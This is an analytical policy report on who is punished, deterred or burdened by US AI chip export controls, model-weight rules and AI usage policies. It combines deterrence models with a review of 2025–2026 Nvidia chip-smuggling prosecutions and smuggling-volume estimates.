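# Who gets caught when AI model and compute controls are enforced

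## The rules and the people they apply to

Governments and AI companies restrict who may buy or rent AI hardware, who may hold a copy of a finished model, and what people may do with one. The United States has the government rules that reach furthest abroad, because American firms design the leading AI chips, and it aims those rules mainly at China. Supporters argue that such controls keep dangerous capabilities from dangerous actors. Opponents reply that those actors evade the controls, while the burden falls on lawful companies, scientists and ordinary users.

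Both sides concede more than this suggests. According to the Asia Society's account of the debate, advocates of tighter limits consider them prudent even as their economic cost rises. Sanders, a commentator in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, accepts that smuggling continues but still calls the chip controls effective because they make AI development more expensive for China. Among the critics, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, grants that the controls have delayed Chinese projects, but objects that they have also pushed Chinese firms to build their own chips and cost American firms revenue. The dispute is therefore only partly about whether smuggling happens.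 Much of it is about a rule's enforcement incidence, meaning how its punishments, deterrence and costs are spread across groups of people and firms. The term follows "tax incidence" in economics, which describes who ends up poorer because of a tax, often not the person who hands it to the government.

### Chips, weights and licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. Most descend from graphics processors, so the industry still calls them GPUs. The best known come from the Californian firm Nvidia, whose H100 is a common unit for measuring computing capacity. In a training run, a developer makes a model by feeding text or other data through thousands of these chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at each step to improve its predictions. The final numbers are the model weights. They are stored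 in computer files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run or change the model.

A hosted model stays on its developer's servers. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface and get back only the answers, so the developer can log or refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and the developer then loses that control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall the files after release and that users can remove the built-in safeguards with some further training. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in which 25 companies and organisations oppose restrictions, also acknowledges that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

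An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. American law also covers "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a resale between two firms in Malaysia can require a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses these licences.

BIS also publishes the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutions and individuals to whom nobody may send specified items without a licence. Under BIS regulations, the government needs a reasonable belief that a party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, which is a lower standard than in a criminal trial. A committee of officials from several departments decides, and a listed party may ask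 in writing for removal. BIS can also list an address without naming an occupant, either because several listed firms share it or because the occupant's name is unknown. The licence requirement then applies to every business that uses the address, including any that has done nothing wrong.

### Four kinds of control

The oldest AI control covers chips. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced ones to China, though BIS has since agreed to consider sales of some earlier models case by case. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply a company with headquarters in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the company itself is somewhere else. A server sold to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai firm is therefore treated the same as one shipped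 to Shanghai.

But a Chinese firm can also rent time over the internet on someone else's chips, in a data centre in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, bases its licence requirement on the amount of computing power involved. For a data centre in Thailand that plans to serve a customer headquartered in China, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips for use above the threshold needs a licence, and so does a data centre that later exceeds it with chips it already has. Systems that recommend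 products or posts are exempt. Other laws instead place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations.

The same rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers at high risk of diversion, meaning the onward sale of goods to a forbidden buyer or country. Sales to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell these chips to a Brazilian start-up with no Chinese customers, but can sell them to the São Paulo office of an American competitor by filing the reports.

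Limits on sharing weights are by far the least extensive of the controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created an export category for the weights of the most powerful closed-weight models. An American company would have needed a licence to give a copy of such a model to a partner firm in the Gulf, but models already open to download were exempt. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS removed the category in November 2026. Washington has imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models either, but *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a House report that cautions American firms against building on them. Proposals for stricter controls keep returning. A writer at Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of every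 user without doing much about foreign risks.

Usage policies are private rules that AI companies write for their own customers. A typical clause forbids distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of the company's model. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, responded to large-scale distillation in October 2026 with measures that included restricting users' ability to edit conversation histories. The restriction is aimed at people copying the model, but it also affects lawful developers who edited histories for innocent purposes.

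One company can face accusations under both model and chip controls, as Moonshot AI did. In July 2026 the Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios then accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable model through a platform designed to evade detection, and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers reached through Thailand. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot got past both a usage policy and the chip controls, then published weights that no government can recall. BIS issued a rule specifically covering that route to the chips only four months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions and the Entity List. By mid-October, Zhou notes, the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

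### Who enforces, and with what

BIS has its own special agents, who carry firearms, make arrests, execute search warrants and seize goods on their way out of the country, according to BIS's *Office of Export Enforcement (OEE)*. They also travel abroad to check whether chips and machines are at the locations listed in the paperwork. Customs officers can also detain and seize outgoing cargo. In the experience of the trade lawyers at Torres Trade Law, many exporters learn this only when they receive a notice of seizure. When customs sets a penalty, it counts a working compliance programme in the exporter's favour and the lack of one against the exporter, which presumably helps large firms more than small ones.

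Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that BIS pursues civil cases, while the Justice Department prosecutes where there is evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct. BIS's *Penalties* lists a maximum criminal sentence of 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. In a civil case, BIS can impose a fine of $374,474 per violation (the 2025 figure, which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a person from taking any part in trade that US export rules cover. If a violation is imminent or continuing, it can do this for up to 180 days at a time without first hearing the other side.

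Private firms do much of the monitoring. Under the November rule, data centres, chip foundries and exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, and risk sanctions themselves if they supply a prohibited one. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster advise cloud companies to log who used which machines and from where, and banks to look out for customers with no business history and newly formed companies that make large cross-border payments. Smugglers' front companies fit that description, but so do a fair number of honest start-ups. A bank or supplier that turns away one of these start-ups has produced a false positive by flagging a lawful customer as a violator.

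AI companies enforce their usage policies themselves. They can block a request, limit an account or close it without a warrant or a judge. These sanctions are mild compared with a prison term, but they are quick and cheap to apply, and a company can use them on very large numbers of people.

### Seven groups

State-backed laboratories and buyers have money, patience and government support. Professional smugglers sell to them, using front companies, false labels and freight routes through third countries. Both groups are sophisticated violators who can spend heavily on avoiding detection. Criminals, in this report, are people who want AI for fraud, hacking or violence. Their skill varies enormously, and most need only access to a model, not chips of their own. Large firms, including chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers, have legal departments and a great deal to lose. Small firms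 must follow many of the same rules without a legal department. Researchers work in universities, institutes and security companies, often with foreign colleagues and often on subjects that filters screen for, such as viruses and software flaws. Hobbyists run models on their own computers or through a cheap subscription, for personal use.

These groups overlap, which can distort any tally. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found Chinese universities among the buyers of restricted chips and judged that most of them had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Their staff are both scientists and state-backed buyers. Smugglers tend to appear in court records as small businesses. In one American indictment, the firm that ordered the chips was called Janford Realtor. A count of small companies prosecuted that included such shells would be a very poor measure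 of what happens to real small companies.

### Punished, deterred, burdened

A rule can affect people in three ways. People are punished when they receive a sanction for a violation, as when a defendant in a chip-smuggling case pleads guilty. They are deterred when they decide against a violation they would otherwise have committed. For example, a data-centre owner in Thailand might consider accepting a Chinese laboratory's offer without a licence, then decline because of the likely sanctions. People are burdened when they broke no rule but are still made worse off. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could access two of Anthropic's models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the company switched the models off for every customer worldwide because it could not check each user's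 nationality in real time.

Some cases are easy to misclassify as punishment, deterrence or burden. When a company closes a lawful user's account by mistake, it looks like punishment, but the user is burdened, because there was no violation. When a data-centre owner turns away a legal customer for fear of getting the ownership check wrong, both are burdened rather than deterred. A smuggler who pays double for a chip has been neither punished nor deterred, but the control has still raised his costs, and Sanders bases the defence of the chip rules on that added cost.

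### What a count of convictions leaves out

Conviction records can't settle the dispute, because a conviction requires that someone broke the rule, that the authorities found out and that prosecutors thought the case worth bringing. Ten convictions could mean that ten of twelve smugglers were convicted, or ten of a thousand. C4ADS looked for restricted chips in Chinese government records and Asian trade data and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume, since it could count only the chips that documents mentioned. A rise in cases doesn't show a rise in smuggling either. Congress gave BIS a 23 per cent larger budget for 2026, and more agents would find more violations even if the number of violations stayed the same.

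The people convicted may also be unrepresentative of smugglers as a whole. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster observe that many of the alleged chip-smuggling schemes showed the warning signs that BIS had listed in its May 2025 guidance. Court records cannot show whether BIS described smuggling accurately or whether investigators find the schemes that match the list while better-run networks, with a plausible customer and a real data centre, pass inspection.

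Deterrence is even harder to see, because an abandoned plan leaves nothing to prosecute. A year without convictions could mean that a control worked perfectly or that nobody enforced it. Conviction counts also omit sanctions imposed outside the courts, such as Entity List designations, civil settlements and closed accounts. People and companies burdened by the controls hardly appear in any record. If a small manufacturer drops a lawful order from Brazil because it cannot afford a lawyer for the licence application, BIS receives no application and prosecutors have no case.

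## How detection and evasion decide who is punished

A small model can show which violators a rule is likely to catch and what would have to change to catch the others. The figures in the examples are illustrative, and some of them strongly affect the results.

### When a violator goes ahead

The economist Gary Becker published the standard account of deterrence in 1968. In the reprinted essay, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a person offends if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but face different gains and losses. Someone indifferent to risk, who would as soon lose $100 for certain as face a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000, offends if the gain exceeds the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment.

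Export controls call for two refinements. Becker's single probability combines two steps, since the authorities must first discover a violation and then be able to punish the violator. American agents may know the name of a buyer in Shenzhen who never sets foot in a country that would hand him over. Evasion also costs money, whether or not it succeeds. A violator therefore goes ahead if

G > d × r × F + E

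G is the gain from the violation. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the authorities discover the violation, and r, for reach, is the chance that they can punish a violator they have discovered. F is the penalty, with fines, confiscated goods and prison time converted into money. E is the cost of evasion, such as front companies, forged papers and longer freight routes.

*Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review of the research, found that a stronger police presence consistently reduces crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. In Florida, offending showed no measurable drop at 18, when people move from juvenile courts to much harsher adult ones. In a later essay, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin argued more narrowly that the certainty of being caught is what deters, because almost all the evidence that certainty matters concerns that step. Detection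 must still lead to some consequence. In one experiment, the threat of a short spell in jail gave people a powerful reason to pay overdue fines. A higher detection rate alone would do little to deter violators beyond legal reach.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary crime and may not carry over to smuggling. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Smuggling chips with false paperwork is more like fraud than robbery. Nagin also attributes most of the deterrent effect of policing to officers whose presence prevents crimes, and found little evidence that better investigations raise the risk of arrest. BIS's closest equivalent to a patrol is probably an unannounced visit to a data centre, while an inquiry into servers that left the country a year ago is an investigation.

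### Who ends up punished

A group's share of the people punished depends on its size as well as its risk. If a group has N violators, the authorities can expect to punish N × d × r of them, and the group's share is that number divided by the total for all groups. Suppose 1,000 casual violators each move one unit of a restricted good in a year, while ten professional networks, each counted as one violator, move 1,000 units apiece.

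| | Casual violators | Sophisticated violators |
|---|---|---|
| Number (N) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Units moved by each | 1 | 1,000 |
| Share of all units moved | 9% | 91% |
| Detection rate (d) | 20% | 10% |
| Reach (r) | 100% | 30% |
| Expected number punished (N × d × r) | 200 | 0.3 |
| Share of those punished | 99.85% | 0.15% |

The authorities would punish about 200 casual violators a year and one network roughly every three years, although the networks move 91 per cent of the goods.

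This alone does not show that the authorities go after easy targets. There are so few networks that even if the authorities discovered and punished all ten, networks would make up less than 5 per cent of those punished. The risk to each violator is a fairer comparison, and here it is 20 per cent for a casual violator and 3 per cent for a network. The ranking changes if one counts goods. In an average year agents discover 200 units from casual violators and 1,000 from a single network, whose members will probably never stand trial. An agency could truthfully report both that most of the goods it found came from networks and that nearly everyone it punished was a casual violator.

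The result also depends on the kind of control. Few hobbyists have reason to smuggle a server of H100s, so chip controls probably have few casual violators. If there were five instead of 1,000, the expected numbers punished would be 1 casual violator and 0.3 networks, and the networks' share of those punished would rise to 23 per cent. A usage policy covers everyone with an account, so casual violators can easily outnumber professionals by thousands to one.

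### Who gives up

The table takes the number of violators as given, but the rule also affects how many people break it, and it can deter casual violators without deterring networks. Suppose that both gain $2,000 a unit and face a penalty of $20,000 a unit. A casual violator with one unit has a 20 per cent chance of being penalised, so the expected penalty is $4,000, which is more than the gain. A network with 1,000 units gains $2 million and has a 3 per cent chance of a $20 million penalty, so its expected penalty is $600,000. Even if it also spends $500,000 on evasion, it still expects to make $900,000.

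If everyone knew these odds, all 1,000 casual violators would stop, and almost nobody would be left to punish. Some of the amateurs who still get caught may have had more to gain. Others misjudged the risk, had never heard of the rule, or had not broken it.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naïve Offenders* (Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser, 2020) extends Becker's model to cover people who misjudge the risk of being caught. Its "sophisticated" offenders know the true risk, while its naïve ones rely on fixed beliefs unless the authorities publicise their enforcement. In one survey the paper cites, respondents overestimated the arrest rate for burglary (about 38 per cent, when it was 14) and underestimated the rate for murder (52 per cent, when it was 90). When enforcement is stronger than naïve offenders believe, they offend more than sophisticated ones do.

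Suppose that 900 of the casual violators know the chance of being caught and stop, while 100 think it is only 5 per cent. Each of those 100 expects to lose $1,000 and gain $2,000, so they go ahead, and agents catch about 20 of them. Suppose also that the authorities wrongly sanction one in every 1,000 of 100,000 lawful traders. The authorities then sanction 100 lawful traders, 20 violators who misjudged the risk and an average of 0.3 networks a year.

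The mix of people punished depends above all on the error rate. A criminal court should impose far fewer wrongful sanctions than an automated system that closes accounts, because it requires stronger proof. A heavier penalty would not improve the mix. Once it passed $40,000, it would deter people who think the risk of being caught is 5 per cent, but it could not deter people who have never heard of the rule, and it would make each wrongful sanction more damaging.

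### Paying more to stay hidden

Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (2006) argues that a heavier penalty discourages some violators but encourages the rest to spend more on concealment, which he calls the detection avoidance principle. In the example, a network could pay another $800,000 for better cover, perhaps a real data centre to show inspectors, and cut its detection rate from 10 to 2 per cent. At a $20 million penalty this would not be worthwhile, because it would save only $480,000 in expected punishment.

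If the penalty then triples to $60 million, the network's costs without the extra cover would be $2.3 million, more than its gain, so it should stop. With the cover, its expected punishment is $360,000 and its evasion costs are $1.3 million, a total of $1.66 million, so it carries on and still makes $340,000. Across ten networks, the expected number punished falls from 0.3 to 0.06 a year while the volume of smuggling stays the same. Tougher policies can even lead to fewer arrests and more crime in the model that Langlais analyses in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*.

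If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can double the punishment, halve the chance of conviction and spend less on police without weakening deterrence. This reasoning, from Becker, seemed to favour very heavy penalties, but Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992) showed in *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals* that it can fail when some offenders are harder to catch than others and the authorities cannot tell in advance which ones. A penalty large enough to deter those who are hard to catch may then be far too large for those who are easily caught. According to *Optimal Enforcement with Heterogeneous Private Costs of Punishment*, a similar problem arises when the same punishment hurts some people more than others, and one remedy may be to raise the chance of detection instead of imposing large fines.

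Sanchirico also doubts that punishing cover-ups more heavily is the answer, since it gives those who still hide evidence a reason to hide it better. He prefers investigative methods that exploit people's mental limits and how easily their arrangements with one another break down. For a smuggling network, that might mean questioning the freight agent and the bookkeeper separately.

### Displacement

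A violator may switch to another route, supplier or tool instead of giving up or spending more on the existing route. Criminologists call this displacement. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, studied it by looking at the features of an offence, such as its payoff and the skills it requires, that make it suit some people and not others. A thief who steals from unlocked cars does not necessarily turn to burglary when drivers start locking their cars.

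Evidence from local crime is encouraging for enforcement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement was the exception, and when it occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. Crime sometimes also declined outside the area or group that the measure covered.

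Professional smugglers differ from most of the offenders in such studies, however, because finding new routes is part of their work. Suppose a new licence requirement closes a route through Malaysia, and switching to another country costs $500,000. A network with an expected profit of $900,000 will switch and keep $400,000. A small reseller whose only contact is in Kuala Lumpur will probably stop. Cases on the old route fall either way, so a drop in Malaysian prosecutions could reflect deterrence, displacement or both.

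### Flagging the wrong people

Companies often look for violators with automated filters, and when violators are rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly lawful users. Suppose a company has one million users, 100 of whom are malicious, and its filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. The filter flags 95 malicious users and about 5,000 lawful ones, so only about 2 per cent of the users it flags are malicious.

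In general, if b is the proportion of users who are malicious, s the proportion of malicious users the filter catches and m the proportion of lawful users on whom it misfires, then

malicious share of those flagged = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × m)

Flagging every malicious user would barely change the malicious share of flagged users. Cutting the proportion of lawful users wrongly flagged to 0.01 per cent would raise the malicious share to almost half. Checking only a group in which one user in 100 was malicious would raise it to about two-thirds. A company can also have staff review each flagged case. If reviewers cleared 99 per cent of the lawful users and kept 90 per cent of the malicious ones, about 50 lawful users would remain flagged alongside 85 or 86 malicious ones, but staff would have to read more than 5,000 files.

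The harm this does depends on the response. Blocking one request is a nuisance, while closing an account can stop a small firm's work. The filter misses only five malicious users, but they matter more if they are the ones who tested it beforehand.

### Costs that do not shrink with the firm

Lawful firms pay to comply even if nobody flags them. They need a lawyer, customer-screening software and a record-keeper, and much of this costs about the same for a firm of any size. If the bill is $200,000 a year, it takes 20 per cent of the revenue of a $1 million firm and 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a $1 billion firm. A small firm that earns ten cents on each dollar of sales would need $2 million of restricted business to cover it. If the firm expects less than that, it makes sense to refuse even lawful orders. Sanchirico notes that sanctions may also lead innocent people to spend more on evidence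 to protect themselves from a wrongful case.

Evasion has fixed costs too. The network's $500,000 in cover works out to $500 per unit across 1,000 units, while an amateur who bought the same cover to move one unit would pay the full $500,000. Large operators therefore pay less per unit both to comply with the rules and to evade them.

### Do large schemes give themselves away?

There are good reasons to doubt the example's assumption that networks are harder to detect than amateurs. A network that moves 1,000 units in 50 shipments gives the authorities 50 chances to notice. If each shipment carries an independent 1 per cent risk of detection, the chance of discovering the scheme is 1 − 0.99^50, or nearly 40 per cent. At that rate the network's expected costs reach about $2.9 million, well above its $2 million gain, so it should stop. The network breaks even at a detection rate of 25 per cent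 over the whole scheme, or just under 0.6 per cent a shipment.

The dispute over sophisticated violators depends partly on the chance that any one shipment is caught, a small number that nobody observes directly, and on whether that risk is independent from one shipment to the next. If an official who has cleared a customer once tends to clear it again, the fiftieth shipment adds much less risk than the first.

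One arrest can also produce a phone or ledger that documents years of earlier shipments, and a larger network includes more people who might talk. The $20 million penalty depends on prosecutors proving all 1,000 units. If they can prove only one shipment of 20, the penalty falls to $400,000. This gives networks a reason to replace their front companies regularly, so that each set of papers covers only a few deals.

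Sanders's defence of controls does not depend on arrests. In the example, tripling the penalty cut the number of networks punished by four-fifths, but it also cut each network's profit from $900,000 to $340,000. Less profitable networks would have closed, and the rest would probably have charged their customers more. Sanchirico counts money spent on concealment as a loss to society, but a government trying to slow a rival's laboratories may welcome the waste. The effect of higher prices depends on the buyer. A company that resells computing time may buy fewer chips, whereas a state-backed laboratory may simply pay.

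### Evidence that would separate the cases

Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, studied an authority that sees how many offenders its monitors detect, but not how hard the monitors work or how much misbehaviour there is. Such an authority could see 30 cases whether lax monitoring caught 10 per cent of 300 violators or strict monitoring deterred 200 of them and caught 30 per cent of the rest.

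Random inspections would help most. If BIS visited randomly chosen data centres as well as suspicious ones, it could estimate how common violations are and what share its ordinary methods miss. Case files could also record how many units each scheme moved, how long it ran and what first exposed it. Long-running schemes exposed only by an informer would suggest that routine checks miss professional evaders.

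The premium that buyers pay for smuggled chips over the lawful price is a rough measure of what evasion costs. If the premium rose and the volume of smuggled chips fell, that would suggest enforcement was deterring smugglers. If cases disappeared on one route while the premium and total volume barely changed, smugglers would more likely have moved to other routes.

Enforcement errors and the burden on small firms each need to be recorded. Companies could have staff recheck a random sample of closed accounts, because successful appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone contested. Useful measures of the burden on small firms would be the number of licence applications by company size and the number of suppliers that stopped taking lawful foreign orders after a rule changed.

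## Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips into China

Between August 2025 and October 2026, American prosecutors brought five cases over Nvidia chips smuggled to China. These cases, together with outside estimates of the whole trade, give real figures for quantities that had to be assumed in the model, such as how large a scheme can grow and how much of the smuggling is discovered.

### How the chips reach China

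Prosecutors describe much the same sequence each time. A company with no obvious tie to China orders chips, or servers that contain them, and declares that it or a customer in a third country will use them. The goods go to Southeast Asia, often to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where exports needed no American licence at the time. A broker then has them repackaged and sends them on to China.

Money from China often pays for the chips. Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled real estate, and its partners received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reports that the people behind the front company allegedly looked for Chinese customers before ordering the chips.

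Once the chips are in China, selling them is legal. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites 2024 newspaper investigations in which reporters found more than 70 distributors in one case and nearly 100 shops in another. Some sold a few dozen chips a month, and one vendor described a single order for 2,000. American authorities can do little to these sellers while they stay in China. The risk of prison falls on the people who handle the chips earlier: the owner of the front company, the supplier, the broker and the freight agent.

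### The people facing charges

The table gives the latest reported step in each case. An indictment or criminal complaint is only an accusation. A guilty plea settles guilt without a trial, and sentencing sometimes follows a year or more later. The values are prosecutors' allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Who faces charges | Value or quantity | Latest reported step |
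|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the company | Tens of millions of dollars, over 20 shipments | Complaint, August 2025 |
| Hao Global, Houston | Alan Hao Hsu and his company; Benlin Yuan, head of a Beijing firm's US subsidiary; Fanyue Gong, owner of a New York technology company | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty, trial postponed in June 2026 |
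| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owners of the front company; Brian Raymond, a supplier; Jing Chen, who allegedly helped find buyers | 400 A100 chips exported, two further shipments stopped | Indictment and arrests, November 2025 |
| Supermicro, New York | Wally Liaw, co-founder; Steven Chang, head of the Taiwan office; Willy Sun, broker | $2.5 billion sold to a front company, at least $510 million of it diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
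| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Greg Lui, owner | More than $300 million | Indictment and arrest, October 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Nine people | 74 of 130 B300 servers | Indictment, August 2026 |

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), which also reports the Keelung indictment, counts 14 defendants in the American cases. That makes 13 people and Hao Global. It mentions judgments and guilty pleas without saying whose they are, so some defendants' cases may be further along than the table shows.

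The dollar values in these cases measure different things. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Southeast Asian front company in the Supermicro case bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million of them went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. The $160 million in the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* includes chips that Hsu and others only tried to export. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that reached China, based on the plea deal. Those were worth about $44 million at roughly $25,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's entries for two other schemes. Agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

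Two defendants have agreed to help prosecutors, which supports the earlier point that a larger network contains more people who might talk. Sun must provide information and testimony if asked, and Covering Katy News, a local outlet in Texas, reported that Hsu could receive a shorter sentence for cooperating. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027.

The Houston case has been harder to bring to trial. Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China, which also noted that the government relaxed its rules on the day it announced the case. Many of the smuggled chips were the same model that the government was now letting Nvidia sell to China. A later policy change like this can weaken a prosecution even if the shipments were illegal when they were made. In June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material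 on the change, and Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reported that he had indicated he would otherwise dismiss the case. He soon withdrew the order and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

### How much smuggling there is

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate excludes computing power Chinese firms rent abroad.

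The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with the chips that leave lawful supply chains. Epoch listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, which totalled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total because some allegations may be false or overstated and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming a detection rate with a median of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent range from 10 to 80. The resulting median is about 530,000. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 would give 1.13 million, but the calculation also includes the discounts and the full range of detection rates.

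The other calculation starts from the Chinese market. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors in 2024 (an estimated 38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result is about 700,000. Epoch gave the first calculation more weight when combining the two because it rests on indictments with specific quantities.

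Nobody has measured the 25 per cent detection rate. Epoch took it from research on tax evasion, where the rate is about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 per cent. Epoch argues that the rate should be fairly high because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. Since Epoch assumed this rate to make its estimate, the estimate is not evidence of how well enforcement works.

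The market calculation offers a rough check because it does not use the detection rate. If every allegation were true, 282,000 out of 700,000, or 40 per cent of the trade, would have surfaced. But the interval for the market figure runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million, which is compatible with anything from 12 per cent to almost complete detection. "Surfaced" also includes appearing in a newspaper, so this is not a conviction rate.

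Two other estimates are of similar size. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch's total is higher partly because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk projected its figure from the CNAS one and Epoch modelled its market calculation on the same work.

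Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. For part of 2025, the US government also blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, which gave buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. Most of the prosecutions came at the end of that period or later, so the estimates cannot show whether they deterred anyone. Epoch suggests that breaking up several large operations may have reduced smuggling since then, but does not estimate by how much.

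### Two schemes and the rest

Epoch's list contains 12 alleged schemes, and two of them dwarf the others.

| Alleged scheme | H100-equivalents | Share of alleged total | People facing American charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 50% | 3 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 39% | 0 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 0.6% | 3 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 0.6% | 2 |
| Janford Realtor | 126 | 0.04% | 4 |

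The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together account for about 89 per cent of the alleged volume. Nine of the 12 people counted in the table are charged over the three small schemes, which account for just over 1 per cent. Lui was arrested after Epoch's study. If his servers held as much capacity per dollar as the Supermicro ones, $300 million would correspond to about 17,000 H100-equivalents, much more than the three small cases combined and about an eighth of the Supermicro volume.

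These shares rest on allegations. Counting only the $510 million that prosecutors specifically trace to China would cut the Supermicro figure to about 29,000, but the two schemes would still account for about 82 per cent. If, in addition, none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, Supermicro alone would make up about half of the remaining total.

The list may also exaggerate how concentrated smuggling is, because reporters can more easily notice a scheme worth billions than a suitcase of chips. Epoch is unsure how much of the stock in Chinese shops comes from large operations and how much from many small ones. The list's smallest entry, six chips that a college student brought in, came from reporting on the resale market.

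### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. According to reporting that Epoch cites, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks at Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch bases its entry on the difference of about 50,000. This gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch allows that none may have reached China.

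*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that the company's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity in November 2023, three weeks after Washington blocked chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Four days later, Nvidia certified the company as a cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it signed the Chinese firm Alibaba as its main customer and borrowed enough to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

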